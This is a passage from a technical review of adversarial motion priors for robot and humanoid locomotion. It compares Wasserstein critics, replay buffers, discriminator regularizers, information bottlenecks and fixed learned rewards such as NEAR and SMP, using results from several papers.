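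But the bounded loss no longer measures the Wasserstein distance. If the slope were unlimited, the best bounded critic would give nearly 1 wherever the clips are denser and nearly −1 wherever the policy's motion is denser. The loss would then measure total variation, which Arjovsky and colleagues list among the distances that stay at their maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap. With the slope limit, the loss still saturates, but at larger distances. At η = 0.4 and a slope of at most 1, the tanh values can differ by up to 1.52 for points 5 units apart, 1.93 at 10 units and 2.00 at 20 units. The bound makes the critic easier to use but removes some of the sensitivity to distance that motivated using it.

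Tang and colleagues tested the change in three training runs, one for each loss, with the same random seeds and other settings. The plain Wasserstein run failed, with large swings in both the scores and the reward. With cross-entropy, the policy learned only to walk on tiptoe in a nearly standing posture, which they classify as mode collapse. With the bounded version, the policy learned the full range of gaits, and the reward was much steadier.

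HumanMimic compares only one run per loss, which isn't enough to show how often each loss fails, and settings chosen for the bounded critic may not have suited the others. It also doesn't test least squares, the loss in the original AMP. The paper is therefore better evidence that an unbounded critic can fail with an exponential reward than that a bounded critic outperforms AMP.

### A sprinting humanoid and its non-negative reward

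*Push the Limit* applied a similar design to a real robot 1.8 m tall. A lighter version of the robot, weighing 60 kg, ran 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. The system has four critics, one each for standing, turning in place, walking and running, and only the critic for the commanded skill supplies the style reward. The loss has a tanh bound like HumanMimic's, with a scale of 0.3, and the reward also contains the bound:

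r = exp(tanh(0.3f)) − 1/e.

This reward lies between 0 and 2.35. According to the paper, policies ended episodes early to avoid negative style rewards until this mapping removed the negative values. The exponential alone guarantees a positive reward. Subtracting 1/e lowers the minimum from 0.37 to 0, so the worst motion earns nothing for staying upright.

The gradient penalties apply at both reference and policy transitions, and they use the sixth power of the slope instead of the square. With the coefficient of 5, the penalty is 0.08 at a slope of 0.5, 5 at a slope of 1 and 320 at a slope of 2, so it acts much like a soft cap on the slope at those transitions.

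The higher exponent also makes the slope less dependent on how bad the policy is. In the two-point example, if the score is a straight line and we ignore the tanh bound, the slope that minimizes the loss with a squared penalty is proportional to the distance between the points. Moving them ten times further apart therefore makes the slope ten times steeper. With a sixth-power penalty, it becomes only 1.6 times steeper. Neither version penalizes a sharp change in the score between the two datasets.

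*Push the Limit* has no ablation of the Wasserstein loss, the bound or the penalties. Its experiments instead change the policy's memory of past observations, the reward for turning, and the number of critics. The last of these is still informative, because it shows that a Wasserstein critic doesn't prevent mode collapse by itself. With a single critic for all four skills, the robot stopped turning in place:

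| On a command to turn at 0.6 rad/s | Four critics | One shared critic | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual turning rate (rad/s) | 0.59 | 0.08 | not reported |
| Time with both feet on the ground | 32% | 97% | not reported |
| Time-warped distance from the turning clips | 2.62 | 5.66 | 5.76 |

Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the critic to optimality makes mode collapse impossible, because a generator collapses by settling on the points that a fixed discriminator scores highest. Here the shared critic wasn't conditioned on the commanded skill. It scored good standing and good turning about equally, so the style reward did not favour turning when the robot was commanded to turn. The task reward did, but only by about 0.03 per step. With a separate critic for turning, the advantage rose to between 0.10 and 0.12.

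The shared critic scored the collapsed motion lower than either correct standing or correct turning, so the policy was not exploiting an accidentally high score. Instead, the combined reward was too weak to move the policy away from a poor compromise.

### Little difference on ordinary gaits

The cleanest comparison on everyday movement comes from Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Think on your feet*. They trained the N1, a humanoid 0.95 m tall, to follow speed commands, and replaced a least-squares loss with a Wasserstein loss while keeping the rest of the system. The time-warped distances from the human clips hardly changed:

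| Gait | Least squares | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,418 ± 20 | 1,403 ± 24 |
| Jogging | 1,638 ± 21 | 1,640 ± 19 |
| Walking backwards | 756 ± 2 | 757 ± 2 |
| Turning | 1,075 ± 4 | 1,080 ± 5 |

Huang and colleagues nevertheless credit the Wasserstein loss with more varied motion, because its style rewards formed several peaks during training while those of plain AMP formed one. But the same movements could produce one peak under one critic and several under another, so the number of peaks doesn't measure how many different movements there are. Checking which clips the rollouts match would have tested the claim directly.

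When both versions were trained without the module that estimates the robot's velocity and hidden state, the Wasserstein policy followed speed commands even worse than plain AMP. Changing the loss didn't make up for the missing estimates.

Wang and colleagues report a modest benefit from using a bounded critic for their soccer-playing humanoid. The policy they trained with a least-squares discriminator kept the overall style but moved less naturally. Together with WASABI's results for leap and wave, this suggests that least squares is usually adequate for gaits that the robot can come close to early in training.

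### When to try a critic

A Wasserstein critic is most worth trying for a motion far beyond the policy's early ability, such as a flip learned from a recording without joint angles. In that case, the logs should show discriminator saturation. If joint angles are available, starting some episodes from poses in the clips is a simpler first step.

The next choice is the reward formula. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors*, give another example of a bounded one. They put a humanoid on passive roller skates and used the tanh loss with a one-centred penalty and the reward 2(1 + tanh(0.4f)). They didn't compare it with other losses. The three formulas treat the same critic score quite differently:

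| Critic score f | Tang and colleagues | *Push the Limit* | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.632 | 2 |
| 5 | 148 | 2.10 | 3.93 |

All three rewards are nearly flat for very low scores, so an improvement from −10 to −5 can change the reward almost as little as it would under AMP's clip. HumanMimic's reward is the easiest to exploit at high scores, because a movement that scores 5 by accident earns 148 times as much as one that scores 0. The ratio is about 3 for the sprinting robot and 2 for the skating one.

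Normalization preserves differences between low scores, so it is the better choice when the policy starts far from the clips and has no task reward. Its drawback with a task reward is that the style reward keeps a standard deviation of about 1 even when the policy has almost matched the clips and the remaining differences are mostly noise. The average style reward also stays near zero, so plotting it no longer shows progress.

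Running statistics can lag behind the critic as well. Suppose the critic's scores all fall by two standard deviations before the running mean adjusts. The reward at every step then drops by 2, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the expected return falls by up to 200. The value function has to learn this change even though the robot is moving as before. Rescoring a fixed batch of transitions shows how fast the critic is drifting, and a lower critic learning rate slows the drift.

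A normalized reward also needs a termination penalty like WASABI's. The rewards in the table don't need one because they are never negative, though they favour survival, as AMP's reward does.

To limit the critic's slope, penalising its gradient at points between the datasets is closer to the theory than WASABI's penalty, which applies only to reference data. This approach has some practical support outside pure Wasserstein systems. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that a one-centred penalty worked better than AMP's for the discriminator of a general-purpose humanoid controller.

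If the critic's slope stays steady, the gap between its mean scores on the clips and on the policy's motion can measure progress. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the equivalent number tracked image quality well. The gap has to be computed from the raw scores, before any tanh or normalization. It is comparable only within one run because, as *Push the Limit* points out, scores from different Wasserstein critics don't share a common scale.

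## Replay buffers, slower updates and other limits on the discriminator

A gradient penalty or a Wasserstein loss changes what the discriminator optimizes. Most systems also limit the discriminator in other ways, such as mixing old motion into its training data, slowing its updates or reducing its inputs. The most common of these is the replay buffer, which AMP has had from the start.

### What the replay buffer does

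AMP's replay buffer holds 100,000 of the policy's transitions. Each training round adds 4,096, so the buffer covers about 24 rounds, or 56 minutes of motion. Each discriminator update uses 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the buffer. Only about 10 of those buffer transitions come from the latest policy.

The buffer delays the discriminator's reaction to new behaviour. Suppose that standing still makes up 4% of the clips, and that a policy which has never stood still suddenly does so 80% of the time. An ideal discriminator trained only on the latest rollouts would give standing a reward of 0.09 straight away under AMP's formula. An ideal discriminator trained on the buffer takes 24 rounds to get there:

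| Rounds since the policy began standing | Share of standing in the buffer | AMP reward for standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.31 |
| 12 | 40% | 0.17 |
| 24 | 80% | 0.09 |

The score now estimates how common a movement is in the clips compared with the average of the last 24 policies, rather than with the current policy. A new exploit therefore keeps a high reward for longer.

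The buffer helps when the policy gives up the exploit. If the policy stops standing altogether and the discriminator is trained only on the latest rollouts, standing appears only in the clips. The discriminator's ideal score for standing is then 1, which earns the full reward and gives the policy an incentive to start standing again. With the buffer, standing makes up 40% of the stored motion twelve rounds later, so it earns a reward of only 0.17.

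The replay buffer covers only a small part of training. AMP trains on 100 to 300 million samples, or about 24,000 to 73,000 rounds of 4,096 transitions, but if the policy returns to an old exploit after 50 rounds, the buffer will no longer contain any examples of it. The discriminator's weights may retain some information about the exploit for longer, since they change only gradually.

AMP's policy also changes slowly. Its PPO clipping threshold is 0.02, so an update gains nothing by changing an action's probability by more than about 2%. Successive policies are therefore similar, which keeps the error in the density ratio small. This similarity also means the buffer contains less variety than "24 policies" suggests.

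The number of rounds a replay buffer covers depends on its size and the number of transitions per round. Escontrela and colleagues collected 126,720 transitions per round from their simulated robots. At that rate, a buffer of 100,000 transitions would hold less than one round, and covering 24 rounds would take about 3 million.

A replay buffer also makes the discriminator's accuracy harder to interpret. Old, clumsy motion is easier to recognize, so accuracy on the buffer can stay high while accuracy on the newest rollouts falls. Logging the two accuracies separately helps reveal this.

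### Evidence on buffer size

Peng and colleagues don't report training AMP without the buffer. The closest test is in a large study of adversarial imitation by Orsini and colleagues, who compared discriminator buffers of 300,000, 1 million and 3 million transitions and found that larger was better.

That result supports using a large buffer, but every agent had a buffer, so it doesn't show what happens without one. The agents also used off-policy algorithms, which learn from far fewer samples than PPO, so a buffer of 3 million covers much more of their training than it would in AMP. The scores measured success at the task, so they can't show whether a larger buffer prevents exploitation.

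In *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025) combined AMP with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on 1.95 seconds of a dog walking and trotting. Their replay buffer holds 1 million transitions from 4,096 robots running in parallel, so it covers only 244 steps of each robot's motion, or about seven seconds.

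The reported discriminator reward is higher for SAC than for PPO, but each run trains its own discriminator, so a higher reward may only mean that the discriminator gives higher scores to the same motion. The comparison also changes the whole learning algorithm without varying the buffer, so it provides little evidence about replay itself.

### Seven regularizers compared

A replay buffer does nothing to stop the discriminator from memorizing the clips. Researchers usually address both memorization and perfect separation with regularizers, which constrain the network or its loss. The largest comparison of these regularizers is still the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues.

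They first trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings and discarded the options that did clearly worse, then trained more than 250,000 agents on the remaining options. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. The score was the average return over all of training, so it favoured agents that learned quickly.

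| Regularizer | How it works | Best setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch an input | Limit of 1 per layer | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty | Penalizes the slope between the two datasets | Coefficient of 1 | Slightly worse |
| Dropout | Randomly sets inputs and hidden units to zero | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units | Slightly worse |
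| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights at every update | Coefficient of 10 | Slightly worse |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of reference and policy data, with blended labels | Uniformly random blends | Better than no regularizer |
| PUGAIL | Assumes that some of the policy's data is already good | Assumed share of 70% | Needs a very low learning rate |
| Entropy bonus | Penalizes confident outputs | Coefficient of 0.03 | Needs a very low learning rate |

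The researchers were surprised that dropout and weight decay worked well, because they had not seen either used in adversarial imitation. On the four easiest bodies, agents did very well without any explicit regularizer. The choice of regularizer mattered more on the humanoid and the robot hand.

Regularization helped most with human demonstrations. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better on those tasks, and Orsini and colleagues suggest this is because a discriminator overfits more easily to the quirks of human data. In a final test with 30 seeds and the best settings, PUGAIL beat spectral normalization on the two human tasks, although it had ranked low overall.

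The ranking from Orsini and colleagues conflicts with the earlier result of Blondé and colleagues, who found that spectral normalization helped only slightly and the gradient penalty helped a great deal. Blondé and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, while Orsini and colleagues varied them widely and did well without any regularizer on the same walking bodies. This broader search makes the Orsini ranking more credible for off-policy imitation. The ranking is less certain for AMP, which uses PPO and has to produce natural motion as well as a high task score.

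### Limiting slopes, weights and logits

One clear advantage of spectral normalization over AMP's gradient penalty is that it also limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change between the datasets. If every layer can stretch its input by at most a factor of 1, a network with ordinary ReLU units has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 everywhere.

In the earlier example, a reference transition and a policy transition were 0.5 apart. Under spectral normalization, their scores can differ by at most 0.5, and the least-squares loss is lowest when the scores are +0.25 and −0.25. AMP's formula then gives rewards of 0.86 and 0.61. With AMP's penalty and a straight-line score, the rewards were 0.76 and 0.74, so spectral normalization separates the rewards more clearly here. Like any slope limit, though, it stops helping a least-squares discriminator once the policy's motion is far from the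 clips.

Weight decay limits the discriminator's slope less directly. The best coefficient in the study was 10, much larger than is usual in supervised learning, but the study used the AdamW optimizer, which multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00003, each update shrinks the weights by 0.03%. The same coefficient would have a very different effect in code that adds the squared weights to the loss.

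A smaller network is another option. A single hidden layer gave the best results on all ten tasks, and the best configuration had 64 hidden units, compared with more than 1,500 in AMP's discriminator. A discriminator that scores long windows of full-body motion may need more capacity than one for a simple walker, but a smaller one is easy to try.

Dropout makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on a single feature. If half of the inputs are missing at random, a discriminator that separates clips from rollouts by one elbow angle fails on half of its training examples, so it has to learn from other features too. Those features may also be irrelevant. Dropout should be off when the discriminator computes the reward, or the same movement will earn a different reward each time.

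Logit regularization can mean extra weight decay on the output layer or a penalty on the squared logit. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the squared logit and a policy transition lies far outside the clips. Cross-entropy alone would push the logit towards minus infinity, but with the penalty the loss is lowest at a logit of about −2.8. GAIL's reward still changes by 0.056 per unit of logit there, compared with 0.00005 at a logit of −10.

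This keeps the logits in a useful range but doesn't make them informative, since a discriminator can still give −2.8 to every movement the policy makes. With a least-squares loss, the targets of 1 and −1 already limit the outputs in much the same way.

### Learning rates and update ratios

Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator's learning rate mattered most when nothing constrained the inside of the network. With PUGAIL, the entropy bonus or no regularizer, performance improved as the rate fell to 0.000001, and going lower didn't help. A rate of 0.000001 is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. With the other regularizers, the rate mattered much less, and 0.00003 was a good choice.

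The formulas suggest why changing only the loss isn't enough. With an entropy coefficient of 0.03, the ideal logit for a transition that never occurs in the clips is about −33, so the bonus hardly restrains the discriminator at all. PUGAIL has a similar weakness. Where the policy's density p_pol is high enough, its ideal output is

D* = η · p_ref / p_pol,

where η is the assumed share of good data. If the policy never produces anything like the clips, p_ref is 0 wherever the policy goes, and so is D*. Both methods therefore still permit perfect separation, and a low learning rate delays it. Orsini and colleagues likewise suspect that the low rate acts as a regularizer.

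The best learning rate depends on the optimizer. Adam, the optimizer in that study, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. At 0.000001, a weight needs around 100,000 updates in the same direction to move by 0.1. AMP uses plain gradient descent with momentum, where the step size also depends on the gradient. Its discriminator rate of 0.00001 is 2.5 to 5 times its policy rate. This reverses the pattern in the larger study, but the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

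The evidence for reducing the number of discriminator updates is weaker than the evidence for reducing the learning rate. When Orsini and colleagues doubled the updates, performance on the robot-hand tasks improved slightly. Lessa and colleagues raised the number from one to four per round to make training more stable when they moved their robot from flat ground to waves up to 3 cm high. Fewer updates did not help Zhu and Wang's robot arm.

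A slow discriminator also takes longer to lower the reward for a new exploit. Mu and colleagues showed how badly policies can exploit a frozen discriminator, which is the extreme case. The discriminator should learn slowly enough to keep giving the policy's attempts different scores, but fast enough to correct accidental high scores within a few rounds. This may take more updates on new terrain, where the policy's motion changes quickly.

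### The variational discriminator bottleneck

Three years before AMP, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, tried to limit the discriminator's accuracy directly. Their method restricts how much information about a movement can reach the classifier:

1. An encoder network converts the input x into the mean and spread of a random code z with 128 numbers.
2. Training draws a code from that distribution.
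3. A single linear unit followed by a sigmoid classifies the code as reference or policy data.
4. A penalty pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve r(z), which is the same for every movement.

The loss is

L = E_ref[−log D(z)] + E_pol[−log(1 − D(z))] + β · (E[KL(E(z | x) ‖ r(z))] − I_c).

E(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, and KL measures how far it is from r(z). The average KL over both datasets is an upper bound on the mutual information between movement and code, which is how much the code reveals about the movement. I_c is the allowed amount, and β is the weight of the penalty.

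Telling two equally common classes apart without error requires one bit of information. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5 for every motion, so the code can't carry enough information for perfect classification. If the software uses natural logarithms, 0.5 corresponds to 0.72 bits, and Fano's inequality then limits accuracy on the random codes to about 95%.

A one-dimensional example shows how this limit helps the policy. Suppose the encoder gives all codes a standard deviation of 1 and centers the clips' codes at +1 and the policy's at −1. The KL term is 0.5, and the two bell curves overlap. The ideal logit is 2z, so a typical policy transition has a logit of −2. If a better movement shifts the code from −1 to −0.8, GAIL's reward rises by 0.057. Without the limit, the encoder could move the two groups much further apart, and the same improvement might barely raise the reward.

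The right value of β changes as the policy improves, so training adjusts it after each update:

β ← max(0, β + 0.00001 · (average KL − 0.5)).

β rises, strengthening the penalty, when the codes carry more information than the limit allows, and falls when they carry less. Peng and colleagues also tried fixed values of β, but adjusting it worked best. A small fixed value made the method behave like ordinary GAIL, while a large one sped up early learning but gave a worse final result.

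### The motion-imitation results

Peng and colleagues tested the bottleneck on a simulated humanoid with five motion-capture clips, one at a time. They trained every version with PPO, as in AMP, and used three random seeds. The table gives the average error in the joint rotations, in radians:

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no added regularizer | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
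| Noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Noise on the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Hand-designed tracking reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

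The bottleneck was much better than the gradient penalty on the four difficult motions and about equal on running. Using both gave the lowest average error of the adversarial methods. The combination helped most clearly on the dance, where the error was 0.15 ± 0.01 with both and 0.40 ± 0.21 with the bottleneck alone, which varied a lot between seeds.

These errors partly measure falling. Once the character's torso touched the ground, the test ended and every remaining step counted as an error of π. A policy that imitated the clip perfectly for 18 of the 20 seconds and then fell would score 0.31, close to several entries in the table. The bottleneck may therefore have improved balance as well as resemblance to the clip.

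The gradient penalty had a coefficient of 1, a tenth of AMP's, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. Peng and colleagues applied the penalty only to the clips and found that adding the policy's data made results worse. Zhang and colleagues later found the opposite for their tracking discriminator, so where the penalty works best evidently depends on the system.

The setup also differs from AMP in that both the policy and the discriminator received a phase variable, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the character's progress through the clip. The discriminator's weights changed with the phase, which made it easier to learn what each moment of a flip should look like. In the AMP paper, Peng and colleagues name the phase variable as the drawback of their earlier system because it limits each policy to a single motion. AMP dropped both the phase variable and the bottleneck, and it is unclear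 how much the bottleneck would add to AMP's other stabilizers.

No information limit can ensure that the encoder keeps style, because the encoder keeps whatever best separates the two datasets. If that is an elbow bent one degree too far in every clip, the encoder can use all the information it is allowed to describe the elbow and discard the style. The bottleneck would then make the score less extreme without making it more relevant.

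### Adding noise to the inputs

Noise can hide a small irrelevant difference of this kind. If training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) to the elbow angle in both datasets, the best possible accuracy from a single frame falls from 100% to about 53%. Longer windows let the discriminator average out some of the noise, so accuracy rises to about 64% with 16 frames. Adding the same random offset to every frame in a window prevents this averaging.

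The same noise also hides real differences of a few degrees, so it suits a feature with a known measurement error better than the whole input. In the humanoid experiments, input noise nearly halved the error on the backflip but raised it on the cartwheel and the run. Peng and colleagues attribute the weak results to the network's ability to learn a representation that makes the noise negligible. For example, when noise is added to a hidden layer, the network can make that layer's activations ten times larger. The KL term in the bottleneck prevents this by penalizing larger codes.

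### Fewer inputs and separate body parts

If you can see in the logs that the discriminator relies on an irrelevant feature, removing that feature is simpler than hiding it. WASABI's least-squares policies and Merel and colleagues' humanoid did better without joint angles. But removing too much can hurt, and AMP's rolling character did worse without joint velocities.

Giving each part of the body its own discriminator also reduces each discriminator's inputs. In *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (Chen, Lew and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid walks up to objects and touches them. One discriminator scores the upper body and another the lower body, using five hours of human motion. Chen and colleagues report lower tracking error than with a single full-body discriminator.

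They think the single discriminator linked movements that don't belong together. People in most walking clips swing their arms, so a full-body discriminator can reject a robot that carries a box while walking, even if its legs and arms each move naturally. Separate discriminators for the legs and arms can't use that combination to tell the robot's motion from the clips.

*PMP* (Bae, Won and colleagues, 2023) divides a simulated character into as many as seven parts. When the character had to carry a ball upstairs, using separate discriminators for the upper and lower body hardly changed the task return (0.51, against 0.50 with a single discriminator), but it kept the upper body much closer to the carrying pose. The policy trained with a single discriminator learned to walk at the expense of the pose.

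Using more parts can bring saturation back in another form. Bae and colleagues multiply the rewards from all the parts, so a reward near zero for one part brings the total near zero. Even if all seven discriminators output 0.5, the product of GAIL's rewards is only 0.69⁷, or about 0.08. To counter this, Bae and colleagues randomly substitute trajectories for individual parts, each with a probability of 0.1. Without these substitutions, their character failed to learn the details of a hopping walk.

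Separate discriminators also lose information about coordination. For the seven-part character, Bae and colleagues had to add an eighth discriminator for the shoulders and hips to keep the arms and legs synchronized. Chen and colleagues treat the two style rewards as separate objectives instead of multiplying them. Dividing the body in two and keeping the rewards separate therefore seems the safer starting point.

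### Averaging several discriminators

An ensemble is a group of discriminators with different initial weights that score the same input. Xu and Karamouzas average the scores of 32 discriminators after clipping each score to between −1 and 1. This reduces accidental high scores. If one discriminator gives an unnatural movement a score of 30 and the other 31 discriminators give it −1, the average is −0.03 without clipping and −0.94 with it.

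An ensemble can also make a sharp drop in the score more gradual. If each discriminator's score drops at a slightly different distance from the clips, their average falls in many small steps, so a better attempt can earn a slightly higher score. This works only if the networks differ. Because they train on the same data, they may all learn to recognize the policy's motion by the same feature, such as an elbow angle, and their average would then be as flat as any single score.

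Xu and Karamouzas still needed a gradient penalty with their ensemble of discriminators, because without one the discriminators could easily separate the datasets.

### Which measure to try first

The three faults call for different measures. This table follows mostly from how the methods work, since few experiments measured the faults separately:

| Measure | Memorizing the clips | Fitting the latest rollouts | Perfect separation |
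|---|---|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | No effect | Main remedy | Little effect |
| Lower learning rate | Delays it | Helps | Delays it |
| Weight decay or a smaller network | Helps | Helps somewhat | Makes the score less steep |
| Dropout | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps if one feature is to blame |
| Spectral normalization | Makes the score less steep | Little effect | Prevents cliffs |
| Logit regularization | Little effect | Little effect | Keeps logits moderate |
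| Input noise | Helps | Helps somewhat | Hides small differences |
| Information bottleneck | Helps | Helps somewhat | Limits accuracy |
| Fewer inputs or separate parts | Helps somewhat | Little effect | Removes the cause, if it is known |
| Ensemble | Little effect | Little effect | May soften cliffs |

For a system that already has AMP's gradient penalty, a sensible order is to start with the cheapest changes and make them one at a time:

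1. Work out how many rounds the replay buffer covers. If it is only one or two, enlarge it to about 24, the number in AMP. If the discriminator still accepts old failures, try a larger one.

2. Look for inputs that separate clips from rollouts for the wrong reason, such as a calibration error, and correct or remove them. Regularizing the network first may only hide the problem.

3. Lower the discriminator's learning rate in steps of about three. Stop if new exploits start to last longer or the discriminator no longer distinguishes good motion from bad.

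4. Try weight decay, a smaller network or dropout if held-out clips show memorization. If the score changes abruptly between the datasets, try spectral normalization instead.

5. Add a bottleneck or an ensemble if these changes aren't enough. Both need more code, and an ensemble of 32 also needs more computation. In image experiments, Peng and colleagues found that the bottleneck worked well with a gradient penalty but that training often diverged when they combined it with spectral normalization.

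## Replacing the jointly trained discriminator with a fixed reward

The measures described so far restrain a discriminator that keeps changing as the policy trains. Another approach is to train a network on the clips alone to score motion, freeze its weights, and then train the policy. Because the network never trains against the policy, it can't learn to give all of the policy's motion the same low score.

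### Learning a score from noisy clips

The clips show only good motion, so the network needs bad examples from somewhere else. NEAR, the method that Diwan and colleagues proposed as an alternative to AMP, creates them by adding Gaussian noise to the clips. Take a reference transition x, add noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and call the result x′. The network e trains until its slope at x′ is close to

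∇e(x′) = (x − x′)/σ²,

which points from the noisy transition back to the clean one. Several clean transitions could have produced the same x′, so the network learns an average direction. Going uphill on e then leads towards motion that is more common in the clips. The paper calls e an energy function, with the sign chosen so that higher means closer to the clips.

NEAR uses 50 noise levels, with σ falling from 20 to 0.01 on standardized features, about 14% at each step. High noise trains the network on motion far from the clips, and low noise trains it on small deviations from them. A single network covers all the levels because NEAR adjusts for the level only by dividing the network's output by σ.

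Dividing by σ largely determines the shape of the score. With D features, noise of size σ moves a transition by about σ√D, so the slope required there is σ√D/σ² = √D/σ. A shared function divided by σ has this slope at every noise level if the function falls by about √D per unit of distance from the clips. Moving from 5 units away to 4 then raises the score by about as much as moving from 2 units away to 1. The ideal Wasserstein critic has a similar shape, but NEAR gets it without using any of the policy's data.

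Policy training starts at the widest level. NEAR switches to the next narrower level once the average score has risen by a set fraction, and switches back if the score falls by that fraction. This is meant to move the reward from broad to precise as the policy improves. But with the published formula, each step to a narrower level multiplies every score by about 1.17, which makes the reward steeper without changing which of two movements scores higher.

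Switching brought little benefit in the experiments. With σ fixed at about 9.2, the pose error for walking was 0.49 m, compared with 0.51 m with switching, and the error for running was 0.62 m either way. On a martial-arts crane pose, switching reduced the error from 1.38 ± 0.80 m to 0.94 ± 0.15 m. But when the policy also received a reward for staying up, the fixed level did slightly better (1.23 m against 1.33 m).

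The policy's reward isn't completely fixed either. Diwan and colleagues report that returns often dropped when the level changed late in training. NEAR also subtracts the policy's recent average return from the score and applies a tanh to the result, so the same movement earns less as the policy improves.

### NEAR against AMP

Diwan and colleagues trained each method five times per motion, without a task reward. These are the time-warped pose errors in metres:

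| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

NEAR's results varied more between runs than AMP's on every motion except the spin kick, although a fixed reward might be expected to make training more repeatable. On the mummy walk, NEAR's average speed was 0.33 ± 0.40 m/s, compared with 0.73 m/s in the clip, so the character probably hardly moved in some runs.

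NEAR was clearly worse on both single clips. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to model a whole distribution from so little data. Training a discriminator is easier because it only has to tell two sets of samples apart.

The tie on walking is harder to interpret because the error averages each rollout's distance to all 74 clips, so a policy that reproduced one clip perfectly would still have an error against the other 73. NEAR's walking was smoother than AMP's, with a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 361 m/s³ compared with 736 for AMP and 130 in the clips. NEAR's speed of 1.25 m/s was also much closer to the clips' average of 1.31 m/s than AMP's 1.87 m/s, but walking more slowly may account for part of its lower jerk.

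All these figures come from the 20 trajectories with the highest reward. With 4,096 characters simulated in parallel, that is the best 0.5%. A policy that fell when started from 99% of its starting poses could still fill the sample with good rollouts, so the table measures how well the policies can move but not how reliably they do it.

When the policy also had to reach a target, NEAR had a higher average task return than AMP, with 2.75 ± 0.82 versus 2.23 ± 0.24 for walking clips and 1.74 ± 0.46 versus −0.15 ± 1.06 for running clips. When the character had to reach the target and punch it, AMP's average return was slightly higher and varied much less (3.85 ± 0.76 versus 3.60 ± 2.64 for NEAR).

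### Score-matching motion priors

Mu and colleagues also learn from noisy clips, but their score-matching motion prior (SMP) uses the error of a denoising network directly as the reward. The network is a diffusion model, trained to predict the noise in a corrupted ten-frame window of motion. To score a window x from the policy, SMP adds known noise ε:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the motion remains. The frozen network then predicts the noise, and the reward is

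r = exp(−w · average of ‖predicted noise − ε‖² / μ).

The average covers three fixed noise levels, μ is a running mean of the error at each level, and w is a constant.

The error measures distance from the clips because the network predicts noise as if the clean motion resembled them. Suppose every reference window is the same point, 0. The ideal network then treats everything in x_noisy as noise and predicts x_noisy/√(1 − a), which equals ε + √(a/(1 − a)) · x. Its squared error is therefore a/(1 − a) · ‖x‖², which keeps growing as the motion moves away from the clips.

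The exponential can still flatten this signal, so a frozen network doesn't guarantee an informative reward. With a = ½ and w = 4, attempts 5 and 4 units away have errors of 25 and 16, and without μ both rewards are effectively zero. Dividing the errors by their mean of 20.5 gives rewards of 0.008 and 0.044, a difference that PPO can use. When Mu and colleagues removed the running mean, the backflip error rose from 0.069 m to 0.279 m.

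The choice of noise levels also matters. Heavy noise gives reliable predictions for bad motion but hides its details. Light noise reveals jitter, but the predictions are less reliable for motion far from the clips. Earlier methods picked one level at random for each evaluation. When Mu and colleagues scored the same clip 1,024 times this way, the error had a variance of 1.14, compared with about 0.00001 for the three fixed levels. Policies trained with random levels tended to stand still or fall backwards instead of completing the backflip.

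With these changes, SMP and AMP had the same average error across six single clips, 0.046 m. SMP was better at running (0.067 m against 0.088 m) and slightly worse at the spin kick and backflip. Both methods averaged 0.962 on the style classifier across the 12 walking styles.

SMP's main practical advantage is that its motion model can be reused. One model trained on 20 hours of motion supplied the reward for all 12 styles, whereas AMP needed a new discriminator for each. The diffusion model can also generate starting poses, so policy training no longer needs the clips. However, SMP requires more computation. Training one style policy took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP.

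### How the two priors compare on new tasks

Mo and colleagues ran both methods independently while developing an add-on for motion priors. Three of their tasks also appear in the original SMP experiments. The two papers scale their returns differently, so only the numbers within each pair of columns are comparable:

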